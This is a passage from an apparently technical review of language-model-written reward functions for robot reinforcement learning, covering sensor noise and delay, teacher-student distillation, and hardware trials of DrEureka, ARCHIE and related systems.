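Simple filtering removes most false successes. Averaging four readings halves the error to 0.5 cm and cuts the chance of a false success over 100 steps from 90% to at most 0.3%. Requiring three consecutive readings under 2 cm instead cuts it to about 0.1%. Filtering slightly delays the detection of a real success. When the object is 1 cm from the target, a single reading is under 2 cm 84% of the time, so getting three in a row takes a little over four readings on average, or less than a tenth of a second.

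Both methods assume that errors are independent from one reading to the next. A badly calibrated camera makes the same error every time, so repeating the measurement doesn't help.

Filtering also reduces noise in velocity estimates. Calculating velocity from position readings 0.2 seconds apart instead of 0.02 reduces the noise from 71 to 7 cm/s. But the result is an average over that interval, so it describes the velocity about 0.1 seconds ago.

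A language model could easily add such checks to its code, but Eureka's prompt describes exact simulator variables and so gives no reason to add the checks.

### Late rewards and late observations

Delay can cause a learner to attribute a reward to the wrong action. Suppose a gripper touches a block at step 10 and lets go at step 13, and the reward reaches the learner three steps late. The bonus for contact then arrives as the gripper lets go. A learner that pairs each reward with the latest observation and action will attribute the bonus to letting go.

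A learner can handle a constant delay exactly by treating the last observed state, together with all the actions it has sent since, as the current state. This combined state includes the action that produced the delayed reward, so the learner can credit the right action. But it is also larger, which makes it harder to learn from.

Random delays are harder. *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning for Unobservable Random Delays* (Wikman, Proutiere and Broman, 2026) divides the delay into the time needed to deliver an observation, choose an action and carry it out. When the agent chooses an action, it can't know how long carrying it out will take, so it doesn't know which of its earlier commands have taken effect. This makes the problem a POMDP even if every sensor is perfect.

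A common way to handle varying delay is to hold back every action until the longest possible delay has passed, which makes the delay constant but usually much longer than necessary. Wikman and colleagues instead have the agent send a grid of actions with a row for each possible delay. When the message arrives, a buffer on the robot selects the row that matches the actual delay. They tested this method, ACDA, on simulated bodies with delays recorded on a university library's WiFi. The table shows the best average return reached during training by ACDA, by SAC, a standard algorithm that here ignores the delay, and by BPQL, which assumes the longest delay.

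| Simulated body | SAC | BPQL | ACDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 168 | 2,423 | 4,381 |
| Humanoid | 955 | 939 | 5,606 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,325 | 3,209 | 8,369 |
| Hopper | 616 | 2,825 | 3,203 |
| Walker2d | 514 | 995 | 4,425 |

ACDA's advantage is smaller when the older methods can assume a delay shorter than the worst case. Wikman and colleagues compared all the assumed delays they tried and found that ACDA was still best in 15 of 25 combinations of body and delay pattern.

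These results are about policies rather than rewards, which came with the benchmark. After each episode, ACDA works out which action took effect in which state, so every reward is matched to the right action. A robot whose reward depended on late sensor readings would need the same kind of reconstruction for the reward.

### Training with information the robot won't have

Robot engineers usually deal with imperfect sensors by adding noise and delay to the simulated ones. In *Unleashing Humanoid Reaching Potential via Real-world-Ready Skill Space* (2025), the simulator adds errors of up to 0.01 radians to joint positions and up to 1.5 radians per second to joint velocities, and delays of 5 to 45 milliseconds. The dexterous-hand recipe delays observations by up to two control steps.

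Learned policies can tolerate a fair amount of noise. *Learning to Fly* (2026) tested drones that follow a target by camera. Visual noise reduced the reward of two learned policies by 25% and 27%, compared with 37% and 39% for two classical controllers. The learned policies kept flying in more than 97% of cases, and the classical controllers in about 85% to 87%.

Training can also use privileged state, even though the final policy can't. Distillation trains a teacher policy with the full state, then trains a student to choose the same actions using only sensor histories. Another method gives the privileged state to the critic, a network that predicts future reward to help train the policy and isn't needed afterwards. *From Generated Human Videos to Physically Plausible Robot Trajectories* (2025) combines the two methods for a humanoid. The teacher and the critic receive the positions, orientations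 and velocities of 27 body parts relative to the outside world, but the student doesn't. The simulator adds noise to both policies' inputs but not to the critic's.

Both methods let the reward code use exact simulator variables while the policy works from realistic sensors, as in DrEureka's cube-turning task. But *Guided Policy Optimization under Partial Observability* (2025) points out that a student generally can't reproduce its teacher's best policy. In the Tiger problem, the teacher sees the tiger and opens the right door at once. A student that can't see the tiger and copies the teacher never learns to listen for it, so it has to guess.

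### When a student can copy its teacher

*To Distill or Decide?* (Song, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2025) studies when distillation works in less extreme cases, where observations reveal most of the state. In its theoretical model, each observation identifies the state correctly except with probability δ, when it may be misleading.

If the dynamics are deterministic, old observations stay useful because the student can work out where each earlier state must have led, so its uncertainty shrinks as the episode goes on. If the student makes full use of its history, the total loss from imitation is then at most proportional to δ, however long the episode.

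If the dynamics are random, old observations may reveal little about the current state. In the worst case, the gap between the student's behaviour and the teacher's grows with the length of the episode, and a longer history doesn't help. If each observation has a 1% chance of being misleading (δ = 1%), an episode of 100 steps has a 63% chance of containing at least one misleading observation. Ordinary reinforcement learning avoids part of this problem because it learns which action is best given what the policy can see, instead of copying decisions that depend on hidden information.

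Song and colleagues tested this on simulated walking and running tasks in which the student saw only recent camera images. Without random disturbances, distillation in which the student acts and the teacher corrects it did best on all three tasks and learned faster than ordinary reinforcement learning. Students that only copied recordings of the teacher did worse on the two harder bodies, a humanoid and a dog. When the researchers added random noise to the motors, ordinary reinforcement learning overtook distillation, and its lead generally grew with the noise.

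When the student's motor noise was 0.2, teachers trained with more noise produced better students than teachers trained at 0.2, by a large margin for the humanoid and a small one for the dog. A likely reason is that these teachers choose similar actions in similar states, so a student that slightly misjudges the state still does roughly the right thing.

The rewards in these experiments came from the benchmark, but the result matters for reward pipelines that use distillation. These pipelines should rank candidate rewards by how well the student performs, because a reward that depends on reacting quickly to something only the teacher can see might produce an excellent teacher but a poor student.

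### A critic and a reward that disagree

A privileged critic works well when it receives the same state that the reward depends on. In *Data-assimilated model-informed reinforcement learning*, Ozan, Nóvoa and colleagues (2025) studied a case where it doesn't. They trained a controller to calm a simulated chaotic flow, using sensors that were noisy or covered only part of the flow. An ensemble Kalman filter estimated the rest. The filter runs many copies of a model of the flow, compares their predictions with each new sensor reading, and corrects the predictions according to how uncertain they and the reading are.

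The critic in this system received the estimated state. When Ozan and colleagues calculated its rewards from the true state, its training became unstable wherever the estimate and the truth differed. A critic learns by making its prediction at one step match the reward plus its prediction at the next. If the rewards depend on a state that isn't in its input, the same input can be followed by quite different rewards, which the critic can't predict from that input. They solved the problem by calculating the rewards from the estimated state instead.

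They still measured final performance on the true flow, which matters because a reward calculated from an estimate includes the estimate's errors. Such a reward can also leave out uncertainty. In the squared-distance example, a penalty calculated from the single best estimate omits the variance of the error, which the average penalty includes, so a robot trained on it has less reason to move its arm aside and look. When a robot has only camera images, even estimating the reward takes a separate model, as in *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), and that model's mistakes become part of the objective.

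### Success tests on noisy sensors

Two experiments show success tests failing in opposite ways. In *Autonomous Learning from Success and Failure*, Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues (2025) trained simulated agents to reach a goal using 64 distance readings from a laser scanner (LiDAR). One method they compared gives a reward of 1 when the agent's readings are within 0.1 of those at the goal, and 0 otherwise.

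They then added an error with a standard deviation of 0.025 to every reading. Each error is small compared with the threshold, but the test combines all 64 of them. Even an agent exactly at the goal now has a measured distance of about 0.025 × √64 = 0.2, which is twice the threshold. The share of cases that earned a reward fell from about 64% to 3%. With this many readings, noise hides real successes instead of creating false ones as it did in the earlier example with a single distance.

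Averaging 16 scans of the same place would bring the distance down to 0.05, back under the threshold. The researchers instead replaced the fixed distance with a similarity measure learned from which states tend to follow each other closely. Their agents kept learning at noise levels of 2.5% and 5%, but hardly improved at 7.5%. An older method that uses no reward also failed as the noise grew, so the vanishing reward wasn't the only problem for the older methods.

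*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) studies tasks whose reward depends on events happening in the right order. A reward machine records which steps are complete. In one task, an agent on a grid has to collect coffee and then take it to an office. The agent's position alone doesn't show whether it already has the coffee, so the reward machine has to record this.

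When the thing being detected is rare, many of even an accurate sensor's detections can be false. Parac and colleagues consider a coffee sensor that is right 99% of the time, on a grid where two of the 108 cells have coffee machines. In 10,800 visits spread evenly over the grid, the sensor would detect coffee correctly 198 times and raise 106 false alarms, so only 65% of its detections would be correct.

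Prob-IRM keeps a probability for each state of the reward machine. At each step, the reward is the increase in the probability that the task is complete, minus the increase in the probability that it has failed. The tests used detections that were correct 100%, 90% or 80% of the time. Even the 80% level requires a coffee sensor that is right about 99.5% of the time.

Prob-IRM learned the coffee task at every noise level. An older method that treats every detection as true did well without noise but much worse with it. On a harder task, visiting four places in order, the older method failed to learn once there was noise. At the 80% level, Prob-IRM's performance also started to drop when the sequence had four places, and it collapsed when the sequence had five.

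When several sensors were noisy at once, a hand-written reward machine did worse than the one Prob-IRM learned. At every step, the hand-written machine had a small chance of wrongly moving to the success state, and these chances added up until some episodes ended too early. The 2 cm test with the object 4 cm away has the same problem.

Fixed thresholds were also hard to set. At the 80% level, accepting events with a probability above 0.7 worked well, but a threshold of 0.9 rejected every event, so the system learned nothing. Tracking the belief avoided the need to choose a threshold.

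The agent always knew for certain when an episode had ended and whether it had succeeded, as if a person were watching. This assumption made the problem easier than it would be on many robots, which have to judge success from their own sensors and can't be certain.

### Generated rewards under noise

The rewards in these controlled tests came from benchmarks, from the researchers or, for the learned reward machines, from a logic program, and none came from a language model. The arithmetic applies to any reward with the same terms, whoever wrote it. But the tests can't show how often generated rewards depend on fragile terms, or whether a few rounds of revision would fix them.

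The number of published studies that vary noise, delay or hidden state to compare generated rewards appears to be zero. Searches of preprints found none, although they were not exhaustive. Two studies come fairly close:

- In *LERO* (2025), a language model writes both the reward and extra observation features for teams of simulated agents. The researchers tested the two separately. With one learning algorithm, the reward improved performance by 33% and the features by 22%, but they didn't vary the noise.
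- In *Prompt Informed Reinforcement Learning for Visual Coverage Path Planning* (2025), a simulated drone's reward depends partly on a language model's suggestions for where to fly. Random wind disturbs the drone at every step, but the study's research questions are about the value of those suggestions and about new environments, not the wind.

There is some evidence that the usual simulated scores would miss this kind of problem. *BFM-Zero* (2025) trained a humanoid controller with and without extra penalties, including one on rapidly changing commands. Removing the penalties made little difference to the scores in simulation, and sometimes seemed to improve them. On the real robot, it caused severe instability, partly because the controller used large commands whose effects the simulator doesn't model accurately. A pipeline that selects rewards by simulated score would therefore not favour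 keeping those penalties.

A direct test would take fairly few resources. Researchers could take finished rewards from Eureka and from human experts, calculate them from positions with 0, 0.5, 1 and 2 cm of error, and train new policies on each version. The task score would still have to come from the simulator's exact state, because a score calculated from the noisy positions could also count false successes as real ones.

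## The DrEureka experiments on physical robots

On a physical robot, noise, delay and unknown friction all affect the policy at once. The most detailed hardware test of rewards written by a language model is DrEureka, which Ma and colleagues presented at a robotics conference in July 2024. They tested policy transfer by training policies in simulation and running them on real robots without further learning. In separate tasks, a four-legged robot had to walk and balance on a yoga ball, and a robot hand had to turn a cube. In the walking trials, the researchers also varied the reward and the domain randomisation separately, so the results give some idea of how much each contributed.

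### How DrEureka extends Eureka

While Eureka maximises the task score in the simulator, DrEureka looks for a reward R and a range of simulated physics T that together maximise

F*(A(M, T, R))

Here F* is the real-world task score, and M and A are the simulator and the learning algorithm, as in Eureka's formula. The pipeline has to optimise for this goal indirectly, because it gets no results from the robot until training is over.

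DrEureka starts by adding a safety instruction to Eureka's prompt. A search based only on the simulated score tends to favour rewards that don't penalise overworked motors or unnatural movement. Engineers could add penalties to the finished reward, but they would have to choose the weights themselves, and too large a penalty makes the robot overly cautious. With the safety instruction in the prompt, the language model (GPT-4) chooses the weights, and the search tests the whole reward, including the penalties.

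The instruction for walking is quite specific. The task is to run forward at exactly 2 m/s. The safety part tells GPT-4 that the torso should stay level and about 34 cm above the ground, and that the legs should move smoothly, with small changes in the commands, and avoid their joint limits. GPT-4's final reward has one term for each of these:

reward = exp(−|v − 2|) × exp(−5 |h − 0.34|) × exp(−5 × tilt) × L × exp(−0.1 × change in commands)

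Here v is the forward speed, h is the torso's height, and L is 0 if any joint is beyond its limit and 1 otherwise. The reward is a product instead of the usual weighted sum. If everything else is perfect, a torso 10 cm too low reduces the reward to 61% of the maximum, and a joint beyond its limit reduces it to zero. In a sum, the robot could make up for exceeding a joint limit by doing well on the other terms.

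The researchers next test how much the simulated physics can change before the policy fails. They take the policy trained on this reward without randomisation and try a range of values for each of 13 physical parameters, keeping the others at their defaults. The lowest and highest values at which the policy succeeds become the limits for that parameter. Ma and colleagues call these limits a reward-aware physics prior, because they depend on the policy and therefore on the reward.

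GPT-4 then receives the limits, chooses which parameters to randomise and proposes a range for each, with reasons. The table shows one of its proposals for walking.

| Parameter | Values tested | Limits found | GPT-4's range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground friction | 0 to 10 | 0 to 10 | 0.5 to 5 |
| Added mass (kg) | −10 to 10 | −5 to 5 | −2 to 2 |
| Shift in centre of mass (m) | −10 to 10 | −0.1 to 0.1 | −0.05 to 0.05 |
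| Motor strength (1 = normal) | 0 to 2 | 0.5 to 2 | 0.75 to 1.75 |
| Joint friction | 0 to 10 | 0 to 0.01 | 0 to 0.005 |
| Change in gravity (m/s²) | −10 to 10 | −1 to 1 | −0.2 to 0.2 |

The limits show which conditions the policy can handle in simulation, and these may be very different from real conditions. The friction range included a coefficient of 10 because the policy could handle it, though a real floor would produce far less friction. GPT-4 has to use its general knowledge to narrow the ranges. For example, it halved the range for bounciness because bouncing matters little for running.

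Testing one parameter at a time also misses combinations that a policy can't handle. A policy might cope with 5 kg of extra mass or with motors at half strength, but not with both. GPT-4's narrower ranges make such combinations less likely, but no step in the procedure checks for them.

GPT-4 writes 16 of these proposals independently, and each is used to train a new policy with the same reward. The policies are hard to compare in simulation because each is trained and scored on its own range of physics. The researchers therefore ran all 16 on the real robot and reported the best result and the average.

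### The walking trials

The robot was a Unitree Go1, a small quadruped with 12 joints. It senses its joint positions and speeds and the direction of gravity. It doesn't directly measure its torso's height or forward speed, which the reward code read from the simulator. The student policy that ran on the robot learned from a teacher policy that had access to state information unavailable to the robot.

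Ma and colleagues compared DrEureka with an existing system for the same robot. Engineers had designed both the reward and the randomisation for that system. Ma and colleagues trained each configuration with three random seeds and measured the robot's speed and distance on a 5-metre track in the lab. The ± figures are standard deviations.

| Reward | Randomisation | Speed (m/s) | Distance (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
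| Human | Human | 1.32 ± 0.44 | 4.17 ± 1.57 |
| Eureka, no safety instruction | None | 0 | 0 |
| DrEureka | None | 1.21 ± 0.39 | 4.17 ± 1.04 |
| DrEureka | Human | 1.35 ± 0.16 | 4.83 ± 0.29 |
| DrEureka | GPT-4, average of 16 | 1.66 ± 0.25 | 4.64 ± 0.78 |
| DrEureka | GPT-4, best of 16 | 1.83 ± 0.07 | 5.00 ± 0.00 |

Plain Eureka lacked both the safety instruction and the randomisation, so its result of zero doesn't show which of them it needed. In the third row, adding the safety instruction without randomisation was enough to generate a reward that produced a policy walking at 1.21 m/s.

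The ranking was reversed in simulation, where the policy without the safety instruction ran at 1.83 m/s and the one with it at 1.70 m/s. The plain Eureka reward had a term for speed and penalties for rotation and abrupt commands, but no term for torso height. The simulated robot learned to run with three feet and its hip dragging on the ground, and the real one fell on its face at the starting line. This comparison involves only one final reward from each prompt, so another Eureka search might have found a usable gait, although selecting rewards by simulated speed does not favour one.

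Newer language models can have similar problems. Atasever, Azbijari and colleagues (2026), in *From LLM-Generated Specifications to Learned Quadruped Locomotion*, had GPT-5.5 write reward code for a different simulated quadruped, without prescribing a gait. The policy matched every commanded speed from 0.3 to 2.1 m/s, but even at 0.3 m/s the robot moved its legs very fast and bounced up and down. When the task instead prescribed different gaits for different speeds, the policy trained on GPT-5.5's reward code failed in every run at 1.9 m/s and above.

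### How much came from the reward

With the human-designed randomisation, DrEureka's reward produced an average speed of 1.35 m/s, almost the same as the 1.32 m/s from the human-designed reward. Keeping DrEureka's reward but switching to GPT-4's randomisation raised the average to 1.66 m/s. So about 0.31 of the 0.34 m/s gain over the human design came with the change in randomisation.

This doesn't prove that GPT-4's randomisation is better in general, because the researchers didn't try it with the human-written reward. They found the limits of its ranges by testing a policy trained on the generated reward, so the ranges may suit that reward in particular, and the gain could come from combining that reward with the randomisation.

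The comparison between the two rewards isn't quite equal either. The human design trains one policy for many speeds, which increase gradually during training, while DrEureka's policies only have to run at 2 m/s. In a separate simulation, Ma and colleagues trained policies on each reward with the human-designed randomisation and a fixed target of 2 m/s. Policies trained on the human reward made little progress without the gradual increase in speed, while those trained on the generated reward learned quickly. The generated reward is therefore easier to train on for this one task, even though it led to about the same speed as the human reward on the real robot.

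The results are very uncertain because there were so few runs. If the human figure comes from three runs, a standard deviation of 0.44 m/s gives the average a standard error of about 0.25 m/s, so chance could easily explain part of the 0.34 m/s lead over the human design. The evidence is somewhat stronger for the effect of GPT-4's randomisation with the reward held fixed, because the speeds in that comparison varied less.

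The researchers picked DrEureka's best policy from 16 but didn't select the human design's result this way, so DrEureka's average is the fairer comparison. However, the best policy was only 0.17 m/s faster than that average, so selection explains at most about a third of its lead over the human design.

The track was also only 5 metres long, which the robot covers in 2.7 seconds at 1.83 m/s. A policy that fell just after the finish would get the same distance as one that could have kept running. The distances therefore separate bad policies from reasonable ones but can't be used to rank the good ones.

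Ma and colleagues also ran their best policy and the human-designed one on artificial grass, on an outdoor pavement, and in the lab with socks on the robot's feet. DrEureka's policy matched or outperformed the human-designed one in every condition. Across the terrains, it was 34% faster and travelled 20% farther. The researchers had chosen the policy based on tests on the ordinary lab floor, so selection explains less of its performance on the new surfaces. The sock trial is the closest to the example of the slicker table in the theory section. But the policy was not retrained for that trial, so it doesn't show whether the same reward would still train good walking if friction were always that low.

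### Other ways of choosing the randomisation

The researchers kept DrEureka's reward fixed and tried several other ways of setting the ranges.

| Source of the randomisation ranges | Speed (m/s) | Distance (m) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, given the physics prior (average) | 1.66 | 4.64 |
| GPT-4, given only the parameter names | 0.09 | 0.31 |
| GPT-4, given the full ranges of values tested | 0.08 | 0.28 |
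| Random ranges within the prior | 0.98 | 2.81 |
| The whole of the prior | 1.43 | 4.33 |
| Cross-entropy method, starting within the prior | 1.46 | 5.00 |
| Bayesian optimisation within the prior | 1.28 | 4.00 |

Without the prior, 15 of the 16 policies made the robot jerk dangerously, often triggering its power cut-off immediately. The researchers counted these policies as 0 m/s, so the average of 0.09 m/s must come from a single policy that ran at about 1.4 m/s and reached the end of the track. GPT-4 could occasionally choose workable ranges without the prior, but finding them meant running 15 dangerous policies on the robot.

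The prior wasn't enough without GPT-4. Training with ranges drawn at random within it gave 0.98 m/s, possibly because some of them did not include the real robot's values. Training with the whole prior avoided that problem and gave 1.43 m/s, but the prior includes extreme conditions such as very high friction, and the resulting policies used more torque at the hips on the real robot.

The last two methods in the table learn from real trials. The cross-entropy method tests a few policies on the robot and then tries new ranges close to those that produced the best policies. Bayesian optimisation predicts how well untested ranges will work and uses this to choose the next trial. Each method trained 16 policies, the same number as DrEureka, but had to train them in stages. The cross-entropy method took 10 hours and Bayesian optimisation took 20, compared with 3 for DrEureka. GPT-4's average beat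 both, although 16 trials are very few for methods that have to set ranges for up to 13 parameters with no information about what the parameters mean.

### Could GPT-4 have remembered the human design?

The code for the human-designed system is public, so GPT-4 may have seen it during training. Ma and colleagues argue that this doesn't explain their results. If GPT-4 had memorised the human randomisation ranges, it should have produced reasonable ones when given only the parameter names, and it almost never did.

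The argument makes simple copying unlikely but doesn't rule it out. The researchers had added four joint properties (stiffness, damping, friction and armature, a form of inertia) that the human design didn't randomise, so GPT-4 couldn't have recalled ranges for them from that code. The first policy tolerated joint friction of at most 0.01, so a bad guess for friction alone could have ruined the training even if GPT-4 remembered the ranges for all the other parameters.

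It also applies only to the randomisation, not to the reward. GPT-4's reward multiplies its terms together, while the human reward is a sum of 12 terms, so it is clearly not a copy. But the safety instruction in the prompt mentions torso height, tilt, joint limits and changes in commands, and the human reward has terms for all of these. Some of the engineers' knowledge about what makes a good walking reward may therefore have entered through the prompt, regardless of what GPT-4 remembered.

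### Turning a cube without seeing it

The second robot was a LEAP hand, which has three fingers and a thumb. It had 20 seconds to turn a cube as far as possible, using a policy that couldn't sense the cube.

| Design | Rotation (radians) | Time before dropping the cube (s, maximum 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 3.24 ± 1.66 | 20.00 ± 0.00 |
| DrEureka, average | 4.67 ± 3.55 | 16.29 ± 6.28 |
| DrEureka, best | 9.39 ± 4.15 | 20.00 ± 0.00 |

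The best policy rotated the cube about one and a half turns, compared with about half a turn for the human-designed one. That is 2.9 times as far, or 190% more, although the paper's introduction gives the increase as nearly 300%.

The average is less impressive than for walking. An average of 16.29 seconds means the hand must have dropped the cube in at least 19% of trials, while the human-designed policy never dropped it. Ma and colleagues explain that the task leaves little room for error, so policies tend to do either very well or very badly. A policy picked at random from the 16 could well be a bad one.

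The two rewards also treat fast rotation differently. The human reward stops increasing at 0.25 radians per second. GPT-4's reward for a rotation speed ω above 0.25 is

0.25 + 1 − exp(0.25 − ω)

which keeps rising, towards a maximum of 1.25. The researchers comment that the policy isn't explicitly rewarded for turning faster than 0.25 radians per second. That is true of the task score they used in simulation, but not of this reward code. Since the hardware trial counted total rotation, GPT-4's reward was a better match for the test. This can't explain the whole difference, because the human-designed policy averaged only 0.16 radians per second, well below the point at which its reward stopped increasing.

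The code also has two harmless leftovers: a limit of 2.5 on the rotation term, which the formula can never reach, and an unused weight for an angular-velocity penalty.

The study doesn't report a version of the cube task with the generated reward and the human randomisation, so it isn't clear how much the reward and the randomisation each contributed. The physics prior may have contributed less than it did for walking, since the paper lists nearly the same ranges for the values tested and the limits given to GPT-4. The prompt also gave the real cube's measured mass, 46 grams, and GPT-4 chose a range of 40 to 50 grams.

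### Walking on a yoga ball

Balancing on a yoga ball had no existing reward or randomisation to copy, so it is better evidence that the pipeline can handle a new task. The simulation modelled the ball as rigid, although the real one was hollow, bouncy and soft. The prompt included this mismatch, and GPT-4 responded with wide ranges for the ball's friction and bounciness. These ranges may have made the policy more tolerant of the mismatch, but they don't reproduce how a soft ball changes shape under the robot's feet.

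GPT-4's reward combined a bonus for keeping the torso high, a bonus for keeping the feet near the top of the ball, and two penalties for abrupt or large commands. Neither bonus varies much while the robot is on the ball. For example, moving the feet from 30 cm to 10 cm from the top raises the reward by about 0.08 out of roughly 3.4. The reward is therefore close to a constant bonus for every step before a fall, which does no harm here because the task is to stay on the ball.

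The published record of the search includes one successful revision, in which GPT-4 doubled the weight of the height bonus, changed the form of the bonus and made the penalty for abrupt commands five times larger. The average task score during training rose from 116 to 408.

In the lab, the real robot stayed on the ball for 15.4 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 4.2. The simulated average was 10.7 seconds, but the simulation included random pushes and varying physics, so the two times aren't directly comparable. A person used a leash to keep the real robot within a small area. The leash was horizontal, so it couldn't hold the robot up, but it may have affected its balance.

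Outdoors, with limits on its speed, the robot kept going for over four minutes. It crossed grass, pavements and wooden bridges, and coped with kicks to the ball and with the ball slowly deflating. Ma and colleagues' project page has an uncut five-minute video and also shows several falls.

The lab and outdoor times can't have been measured under the same conditions. If the robot were equally likely to fall at any moment and fell every 15.4 seconds on average, it would last four minutes in fewer than one in a million attempts. The lack of space may have shortened the lab runs, or the speed limits may have helped outdoors. The outdoor runs show that the policy can work for minutes on a surface that the simulator modelled badly, but they don't show how often it does, because the paper gives no average time or number of attempts for them.

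### What still needed people

Ma and colleagues describe DrEureka as working without human supervision, which is accurate for the search, but people had prepared a lot beforehand. Engineers had already tested the robots' simulators and training code on hardware, and DrEureka used that code's training settings unchanged. People also wrote the safety instructions and the task scores, and selected the parameters that GPT-4 could randomise. For the yoga ball task, the simulator calculated motor forces with a neural network that an earlier project had trained on data from real robots.

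The researchers list three main limitations. Their policies use no camera images, which could help with navigation and handling objects. The randomisation ranges stay fixed during training, although adjusting them as the policy improves might help. DrEureka also has no way to predict which of its policies will work best on a real robot.

The lack of a selection method is probably the biggest practical problem. Testing 16 policies is manageable with a small robot on a short indoor track, but it would be much harder to justify with a large humanoid or a robot working near people, since a bad policy could do damage before anyone identified it. The project page suggests giving the language model the results of real failures so it can adjust the next round of training. That could improve later policies, but someone would still have to run the early ones on a real robot.

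### Later hardware studies

No independent group seems to have published a repeat of the walking trials. Two reviews, *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026) and *Weights or Skills?* (2026), mention DrEureka's original results. The second also describes Eurekaverse, in which a language model writes increasingly difficult terrain for simulated training. A real robot used the resulting parkour skills.

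*Text2Touch* (Field, Yang and colleagues, 2025) is the closest later test of the cube result. Language models wrote rewards for a four-fingered hand with touch sensors, choosing from more than 70 simulator variables. The hand had to rotate objects around several axes with its palm facing up or down. On the real hand, policies trained on these rewards rotated objects faster and more stably than policies trained on a carefully tuned human-written reward, and the reward code was about a tenth as long. This supports the finding that generated rewards can lead to good in-hand rotation on hardware, and extends it to a different research group and a robot with touch sensing.

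Zeng, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *DexSim2Real*, compared their system with DrEureka's randomisation on a robot arm with a four-fingered hand. The six tasks included stacking blocks, inserting a peg and pouring. Policies trained with DrEureka's randomisation succeeded in 65.1% of real trials, compared with 45.2% when people set the randomisation ranges. Their system reached 78.2%. It uses a vision-language model to compare simulated images with photographs of the real scene and adjusts the simulator to match. Two people judged the trials without knowing which method produced each one.

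These results suggest that a language model's randomisation can help on other robots, but they provide little evidence about rewards. It is also hard to tell how much of the difference comes from the randomisation. Zeng and colleagues' system still succeeded 65.8% of the time with hand-set ranges, so its other parts, such as touch sensing and a training curriculum, seem to matter a great deal. If the baselines lacked some of these parts, the comparison understates how well DrEureka's randomisation could work.

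In *HARBOR*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) automated more of the process, using language-model agents to set up the simulated task, write and revise the reward, train the policy and adjust the randomisation. They built the same four tasks in four simulators and ran each resulting policy ten times on real robots. Each cell in the table gives the success rate in simulation, then on the robot.

| Task | IsaacLab | ManiSkill | Genesis | MJLab |
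|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack cubes | 89%, 50% | 94%, 60% | 94%, 60% | 22%, 10% |
| Put an object in a drawer | 94%, 60% | 65%, 40% | 78%, 40% | 12%, 0% |
| Lift a box with two arms | 100%, 80% | 100%, 80% | 94%, 80% | 100%, 20% |
| Grasp with a robot hand | 97%, 90% | 93%, 70% | 97%, 70% | 0%, 0% |

Ten trials give only a rough estimate, since eight successes are compatible with a true rate between about 44% and 97%. But every policy that worked at all in simulation did worse on the robot, and the size of the drop depended on the simulator. The policies from IsaacLab and MJLab both lifted the simulated box every time, but one lifted the real box in eight of ten trials and the other in two. A perfect score in simulation was therefore a poor guide to real performance, as it had been for plain Eureka's fast but unusable gait.

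HARBOR also used information that DrEureka didn't have. Users recorded the real robot's movements so that the agents could match the simulator to them, and people gave feedback on the randomisation ranges. The researchers compared HARBOR's rewards with Eureka's only in simulation, where Eureka failed completely at the cube-stacking and drawer tasks. They didn't compare the generated rewards with a human-written one on hardware, so those trials can't show how much the generated rewards contributed.

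*ENPIRE* (2026) describes a system that does learn from real trials. Coding agents control eight stations, each with a two-armed robot, and revise policies or their training based on how well the policies work on the robots. The policies reached a 99% success rate on tasks such as arranging pins in a box and cutting a zip tie. ENPIRE builds routines that automatically judge each attempt and reset the scene, according to the survey by Li and colleagues.

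## Smaller trials on other physical robots

Several other groups have used generated rewards to control physical robots, mostly in smaller trials than DrEureka's. Many of these trials used robot arms. Unlike DrEureka's walking robot, a robot arm needs the positions of objects, and outside a simulator it has to get them from a camera.

### Two demonstrations from 2023

Xie and colleagues trained policies in simulation using reward code written by GPT-4, then ran them on a real Franka Panda, a seven-joint arm. In one task the arm picked up a cube and moved it to a set position, and in the other it stacked one cube on another. The policies needed each cube's position as input. An image model outlined the cube in the camera picture, and software estimated its position from the matching points measured by a depth camera. This estimate is rough because the camera sees only part of the cube. They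 made small calibrations and added random noise to help the policies cope with the real world. They published pictures and videos of the arm completing both tasks, but no success rate.

Yu and colleagues used a one-armed mobile robot to push and grasp objects. Their planner used the reward while the robot moved, so any error in the estimated positions affected both the reward and the robot's input. A printed marker made part of the sensing easier by giving the table's exact position and tilt.

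The planner also tended to find fast, dexterous movements that the real arm couldn't carry out. Yu and colleagues therefore designed an extra reward term for steady motion themselves and added it only on the real robot. In simulation, they had run ten generated rewards 50 times each on every task. For the real robot, they show example runs of both tasks but give no count.

### A large success reward on a two-armed robot

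*Towards Autonomous Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Robotic Manipulation with Large Language Models* (Turcato, Iovino and colleagues, 2025) presents ARCHIE, a pipeline meant to avoid repeated rounds of revision. It uses GPT-4 to write a reward function once, then trains on the result. The robot is a two-armed ABB YuMi, and the ten tasks include stacking cubes, lifting a vial out of its holder and putting a pen through a roll of tape.

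With no later round to correct badly chosen weights, ARCHIE gives every reward the same form:

reward = sum of shaping terms + R if the task is solved

R = 10 × T × (sum of the positive shaping terms, or 1 if that is larger)

GPT-4 writes the shaping terms. An episode lasts at most T = 1,000 steps, so R is at least 10,000. If the positive terms peak when the robot solves the task, R is at least ten times the total reward the robot has received up to that point.

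This form would fix the problem with the contact bonus in the theory section's example, where waiting was worth 50 at a discount factor of 0.99, which ARCHIE also uses. If success earned 10,000 instead of 10, the robot would push whenever its chance of success was above 0.5%. But an ordinary penalty for rough or jerky motion is tiny next to 10,000. ARCHIE also prompts GPT-4 to keep penalties very small, although a policy is often unusable on hardware without them.

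Field and colleagues solved the same problem differently in *Text2Touch*. Eureka adds a fixed success bonus to the generated reward, and with that bonus none of five language models could write a working reward for the paper's hand-rotation task. Two succeeded once their reward code could scale both the bonus and a penalty for ending an episode early. The other three also needed a prompt that listed the name and type of every available variable.

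GPT-4 also writes ARCHIE's tests for success and failure. The user describes the conditions in words, including distances such as 4 cm between two cubes, so the model mainly translates them into code. In the stacking task, it still left a condition out of one test. An attempt should count as a failure if the lower cube moves by 5 mm or more. The success test checks for this, but the failure test that ends the episode doesn't. Two weights in the same program are marked "manual" in a comment, which suggests that a person set them, although the paper describes the pipeline as unsupervised.

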